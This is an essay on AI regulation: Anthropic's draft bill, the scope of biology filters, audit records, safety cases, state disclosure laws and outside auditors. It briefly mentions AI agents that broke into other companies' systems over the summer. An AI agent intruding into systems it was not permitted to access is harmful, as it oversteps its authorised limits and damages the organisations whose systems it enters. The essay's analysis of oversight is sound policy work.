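Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, points out that setting a threshold for one power does not make smaller harms acceptable. A developer whose model killed ten people could still face lawsuits under the draft bill. Critics accused Anthropic of letting technology companies dictate "acceptable body counts", in the words of Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), but taken literally, that charge is unfair.

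The critics have a stronger argument about how the draft uses the number. Cimino defended the threshold by saying it came from California law. But in California, a material risk of this size determines which dangers a developer has to plan for and report on, and the risk need not be imminent. If that threshold is slightly wrong, a company does too much or too little planning and reporting. In the October draft, the same number, with "imminent" added, determines whether the government can stop a model at all. If the draft also copies California's requirement that the harm come from a single incident, a model could contribute to 200 separate attacks with five deaths each, or 1,000 deaths, without reaching the threshold.

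The number may matter less than the wording around it, since hardly any evidence could show a judge whether a model would kill 40 people or 60. Hashim notes that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The court would therefore do only half of the balancing step in a proportionality test. In June, Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, as Quartz reported, but the draft's burden of proof fits that comparison badly. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, whereas under the October draft the government would have to show that a model was dangerous.

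The charge of self-interest is plausible. Neely observes that companies writing their own rules tend to choose rules they can meet. According to Punchbowl's sources, disagreements with Anthropic held up a planned Senate bill, partly because the company objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions (cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*). But the same reports say that Anthropic pushed for public disclosure of risks, which would burden Anthropic itself. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" that now wants to protect itself. The June order gave Anthropic good reason to fear abuse, so its motives are probably mixed here too.

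Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that a government has to be able to take a model down before debating whether it should, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Cimino had compared the draft to workplace safety law, and Mowshowitz replied that under that law a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. Cimino accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

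Anthropic's June framework contains a reasonable compromise. It suggests allowing provisional measures against an imminent catastrophe and reversing them after a set period unless a court upholds them. Officials could then act within hours on limited evidence, and a mistaken order would end without anyone having to win a case against it. The October draft, as reported, requires the department to go to court before acting.

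### Making a narrow case

People who argue for a restriction can make it harder to stretch by naming the danger, naming what the measure does not cover, and stating what evidence would end it. For a block on research biology, a company might write:

> We block requests for help with altering viruses that infect people, because our tests suggest that the model could help a trained group make such a virus more dangerous. The block does not cover diagnosis, treatment, school biology or plant viruses. We will lift it if a trial large enough to detect a doubling in the success rate finds no such effect.

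Each sentence helps prevent a different kind of overreach. Critics can compare the filter with the named danger. A nurse who gets a refusal can use the list of exclusions to show that it is a mistake, and anyone who later wants to extend the filter to plant viruses has to contradict that published promise. The last sentence makes it harder for the company to find a new justification once the old one has weakened. Published error rates would let outsiders see whether the filter matched the description.

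In August, Anthropic listed the kinds of biology it still blocked and those it now allowed. It did not name a finding that would lift the block, and promised trusted access instead. That may have been more honest than inventing a test, since the company thinks the danger is real and growing. Even so, such a company could say which result would make it block less.

Stating a restriction's limits precisely has drawbacks. A detailed list of exclusions may help an attacker disguise a request as something permitted. An advocate who commits to a test may also face pressure to abandon a sound measure after one badly designed trial. These risks are reasons to describe the limits in general terms and specify the quality of evidence required, but not to omit the limits.

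### When others widen it anyway

People who word a safety concern carefully can't control how others act on it. Anthropic warned about specific dangers from its models, and the Commerce Department then barred every foreigner from using two of them. Allies can widen a measure too. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems over the summer, Hashim argued that it was time for stronger federal bills than the one Congress had received in July. Opponents may describe a narrow proposal as a ban on AI, and some of its supporters may come to favor a ban.

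Advocates can do more to keep a restriction narrow by writing limits into the measure itself. An official can ignore a speech but has to answer in court for exceeding a statute, as the contrast between Singapore's promise and Germany's toll law suggests. Closing off broader powers would also help. The Cato Institute wants Congress to restrict the use of export controls and emergency declarations against AI models. LawAI, a research group that described the June order as a "de facto licensing regime", argues that federal legislation is urgently needed for the most advanced systems. Legislators could still repeal any of these limits, but they would have to do so openly.

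Whether to support a narrow measure depends on how much its limits reduce the risk of a broader one. Suppose a measure would do 5 units of good but raise the chance of a broad restriction that would do 100 units of harm by 8 percentage points. The expected harm is 8 units, so the measure is not worth supporting. If limits written into the law halve the increase to 4 points, the expected harm falls to 4 units and the measure becomes worthwhile. If they reduce it only to 6 points, the expected harm is 6 units and opposing the measure is still the better choice.

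## Ways to let outsiders check a restriction

Written limits help only if somebody can tell when a company or government exceeds them. Most people see only the refusals they receive, so they can't tell whether a restriction has grown, how often it is wrongly applied or whether the danger used to justify it still exists.

A restriction has an *auditable rationale* if the stated reason and the information supplied with it are enough for an outsider to tell whether the restriction still serves that reason.

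### Disclosure and auditability

Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguard on AI development on page 13 of a 319-page system card. But someone who got a poor answer about chip design could not find out whether the safeguard had caused it, and no one outside the company could check its estimate of how much traffic the safeguard affected.

A company can also have a restriction audited without publishing everything. Suppose the company that blocks questions about virus V lets an independent virologist examine a random sample of the blocked questions. If she reports that a third of them had nothing to do with V, outsiders learn that the block is too broad without seeing the questions themselves.

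### What the record needs

An outsider would need a record of eight things:

1. **The danger**, described precisely enough that some activities clearly fall outside it.
2. **The evidence** for the danger, including any that points the other way.
3. **The reach**, both intended and actual. A company may mean to block 1% of biology questions and find that it blocks 10%.
4. **Errors in both directions**, meaning harmless cases blocked and dangerous ones missed.
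5. **Notice** to the people affected, so they don't mistake a restriction for a fault or a weak model.
6. **A route of appeal** to someone who can reverse the decision.
7. **A dated log of changes**, with the reason for each.
8. **A review date**, when the company or government has to justify the restriction again. Unlike a sunset clause, a review date leaves the restriction in force if nobody acts.

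If the block on V turned out to cover every virus, outsiders could use this record to help find out why. They could check the log for signs of gradual growth, the description of the danger for vague terms, and the error rates for signs of a poor classifier. Pretext is harder to detect, because a company can state a false reason as clearly as a true one. But the company would have to keep producing evidence for a danger that was not its real concern.

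### A record for Fable 5's biology block

Anthropic has not published such a record for Claude Fable 5, but a reader can assemble much of one from the system card, the launch announcement and the August announcement in which Anthropic narrowed the block.

| Item | What the documents give | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Help with biological weapons that an attacker could not get elsewhere, including help for well-funded teams developing new ones | Nothing major |
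| Evidence | Tests and small planning exercises | A comparison with people working without the model |
| Intended reach | Harmful and dual-use requests, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, plus a safety margin | The classifier's full rules |
| Actual reach | No fallback in over 95% of all sessions at launch; about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in August tests | The share of biology requests blocked |
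| Harmless requests blocked | An admission that some wrong blocks remain | A rate, ideally for each type of user |
| Dangerous requests missed | An assurance that the August classifier "generally" still caught them | A rate for each version |
| Notice | App users see which model answered; developers' software receives a reason and a category | Nothing major |
| Appeal | A request for feedback; separate access for verified life scientists | A way to contest a particular block |
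| Log | Dated announcements and a change log for the system card | One log of changes to the classifier |
| Review date | Promises to improve precision and widen trusted access | A date, or a finding that would end the block |

The missing error rates matter most. Anthropic tested the new classifier before releasing it, so it presumably has some figures. It could publish how many dangerous requests from a fixed test set the June and August versions each caught, without printing the requests. Outsiders could then judge whether the drop in fallbacks had made the model less safe.

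Anthropic also looks harder for harmful requests that its classifier misses than for harmless ones that it blocks. The system card's protections against weapons misuse include a bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses, but the card mentions no reward for finding wrongly blocked requests. A small payment for well-documented cases would attract reports from nurses and biologists, who can recognise these mistakes more easily than a security tester can.

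Even with these gaps, the record is much fuller than anyone could assemble for the government's June order against the same model, because the Commerce Department kept its letter private and offered no appeal.

### What a change log can show

Anthropic's system card opens with a change log. In the 11 June entry, Anthropic says it changed the safeguard on AI development to use a visible fallback and lists the sections it revised. The log also lists corrected chart labels and a switch to American spelling.

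The log leaves out the old wording, Anthropic's reason for changing the safeguard, and the removal of the estimate of affected traffic from the revised passage. Readers could compare the two versions only if they had a copy of the first or the quotations that critics had saved. Anthropic could fix this by keeping each old version online and explaining each important change in a sentence.

A good change log shows equally well whether a restriction has become weaker or broader. Most other checks in use test mainly for weakness.

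### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The developer writes the case, and a reviewer inside or outside the company assesses it and passes it to whoever decides whether to go ahead. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

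In their illustration, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million a year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside testers. The scope covers public use of the model and allows for one year of expected improvements in how people prompt it and connect it to other software. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer needs a new case, so the timing of the review depends on the model's abilities instead of a fixed date.

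A model that refuses every question could easily pass a safety case, because a safety case only has to show that the system is safe enough. But an explicit risk objective can also help critics argue that a restriction is too broad. Suppose a narrow biology filter reduces the yearly risk to 0.8 in 10 million and a broad one reduces it to 0.5 in 10 million. If both meet the objective, a critic can ask why the company needs the broad filter. If the narrow filter instead left a risk of 1.2 in 10 million, the company would have a good answer, because the narrow filter would miss the objective.

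Real estimates are much less precise than that. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write or review well. They found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners in other industries mostly consider them effective.

OpenAI has begun to adopt the idea. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated test environments during research,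 alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protections against misuse after public release. A safety case built on these safeguards would be an argument that OpenAI had done enough to proceed, so its reviewer would have little reason to object if the company withheld a model for longer than the danger required.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January, requires some of the same information as the eight-part record. A developer releasing a new frontier model must publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must review their safety frameworks every year, and publish and justify any important change within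 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes transparency as the law's main tool, used instead of rules about particular safeguards. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and large developers' duties begin on 1 January 2027.

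Outsiders would learn from these laws that a restriction exists, but very little about whether it is too broad. Neither California's list nor the published accounts of New York's includes the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks. The duty to justify changes applies to the framework, so a company could probably double what its classifier blocks without having to justify the change, as long as the framework stayed the same.

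Companies can also satisfy the laws with documents that are hard to use. California lets a developer put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York also accepts a system card. Both states require developers to publish the information "conspicuously", so a regulator might object if a developer disclosed an important restriction on page 13 of a 319-page document, but the word is vague enough to dispute.

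Over several years, California's incident reports could give the public and officials a good deal of evidence for tightening safeguards and almost none for loosening them. Developers must report deaths and injuries from a loss of control, among other incidents, and the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Nobody has to report that a filter stopped a hospital from using a model. Even a rough annual count of wrongly blocked uses would help correct the imbalance.

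A California law might deter companies from using safety as a pretext, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. A company that hid a commercial motive by citing a biological danger it did not believe in could arguably break this law, but someone would have to prove the violation. The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that sincerely restricts too much would have little to fear.

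### Outside auditors

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of checks, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises as controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

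The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December they agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will also "aim" to have board committees review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

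According to the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditors will assess whether controls are "operating as intended". Whether this covers overbreadth depends on what each company writes down as its intention. An auditor has no clear ground to criticise a filter that blocks questions about measles if the company's only stated intention is to "prevent biological misuse". But if the company has promised that the filter will not block questions about diagnosis or school biology, the auditor should report each blocked measles question as a failure.

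Legislators have proposed stronger audits. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year of passage and every six months after that. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the verifier would see unredacted material and judge whether the developer's efforts to address catastrophic risk were adequate. Illinois requires independent audits but doesn't license the auditors. "Adequate" sets a minimum, so neither system requires auditors to judge whether a safeguard goes further than it needs to.

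Audits should check for overbreadth, since some kinds are fairly easy to measure. Suppose an auditor picks 400 blocked requests at random and finds that 100 fall outside the company's published description of the block. The true share among all blocked requests is then probably between about 21% and 29%. The same method would not work for dangerous requests that the filter missed, because they are so rare that a sample of 400 allowed requests would probably contain none. To measure misses, auditors have to write dangerous test requests and see how many get through.

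### What company frameworks commit to

Company safety frameworks provide a weak basis for either kind of audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

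Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. This makes it equally hard to show that a safeguard is too weak or that it is stronger than necessary. The two biology filters in the earlier example could be compared only because the safety case set a numerical threshold.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They wrote that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless companies log their changes and give reasons. Outsiders face the same problem when a company broadens a restriction. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left companies free to decide later what to do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

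The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and a company may act more carefully than its documents require. Scoring also involves judgement, and companies have revised their frameworks since. The evaluation has a more basic limit for judging overbreadth, because it covers how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk but not the harmless activity that a safeguard prevents.

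Other rankings need the same caution. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency, a month after Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. The grade is a reason to think that Anthropic takes risk seriously, but not that its biology filter was well targeted.

### Secrecy and checking

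Some evidence for a restriction is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped biologists plan an attack would show readers which steps the model handles best. Even an error rate can help an attacker a little. If a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests at random, someone can expect to get one through after about 20 attempts.

A confidential review with a public verdict avoids much of this problem. The reviewer sees everything, and the public learns what the reviewer examined, which methods they used and whether they found the restriction strong enough and no broader than necessary. Companies can also publish error rates as ranges and suspend accounts after repeated flagged attempts. California's law already has a useful rule for redactions. A developer that redacts a published document has to describe the kind of material removed and justify its removal, as far as security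 allows, and keep the full version for five years. New York imposes the same duty, according to PolicyRisk.

The public still has to trust the reviewer, which is harder when the verdict is controversial. Two reviewers who disagreed in public would give outsiders more information than one whose conclusion they had to accept.

Visible safeguards are also easier to probe, which was Anthropic's argument for hiding the one on AI development. That argument supports secrecy about how a safeguard works much better than secrecy about whether it exists. A company can tell a user that a request triggered a biology filter without revealing which word triggered it. Fable 5's refusals to developers' software already work roughly this way. Telling users still carries some risk, because an attacker can learn something about the filter by rewording a request.

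Auditors may depend on the companies they audit, which usually choose them, pay them and control what they see. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced the first four evaluators on 16 November, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described much more limited access. One of the four, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages.

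OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The first point is fair, and OpenAI has supported a California bill on standards for AI auditors. Until standards exist, auditors can at least publish a list of what they asked to see but did not get. The federal draft would require verifiers to report any limits on their assessment. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested assigning evaluators at random, so that a company could not pick a lenient one.

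Even an honest, independent auditor has a reason to prefer broad restrictions. If an attacker gets past a filter that the auditor approved, the auditor's reputation will suffer, but if the filter blocks thousands of nurses, hardly anyone will blame the auditor. A partial remedy is to ask separately whether the filter stops attackers and whether it blocks too much, and to give the second question to people who do the blocked work, such as clinical researchers.

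Finally, companies can game a published target. Suppose a company promises to block no more than 1% of harmless biology requests. Its test set has 900 easy school questions, none of which the filter blocks, and 100 research questions, of which it blocks 50. The rate is 5%. By adding 4,000 more easy questions, the company can bring it down to

50 ÷ 5,000 = 1%,

although the filter still blocks half of the research questions. Separate rates for pupils, patients, clinicians and researchers would expose the trick. Outsiders could also write the test questions, keep them secret and replace them regularly, so that a company could not tune its filter to a known list. And any target for harmless requests needs a matching one for dangerous requests, because otherwise the easiest way to meet it is to switch the filter off.
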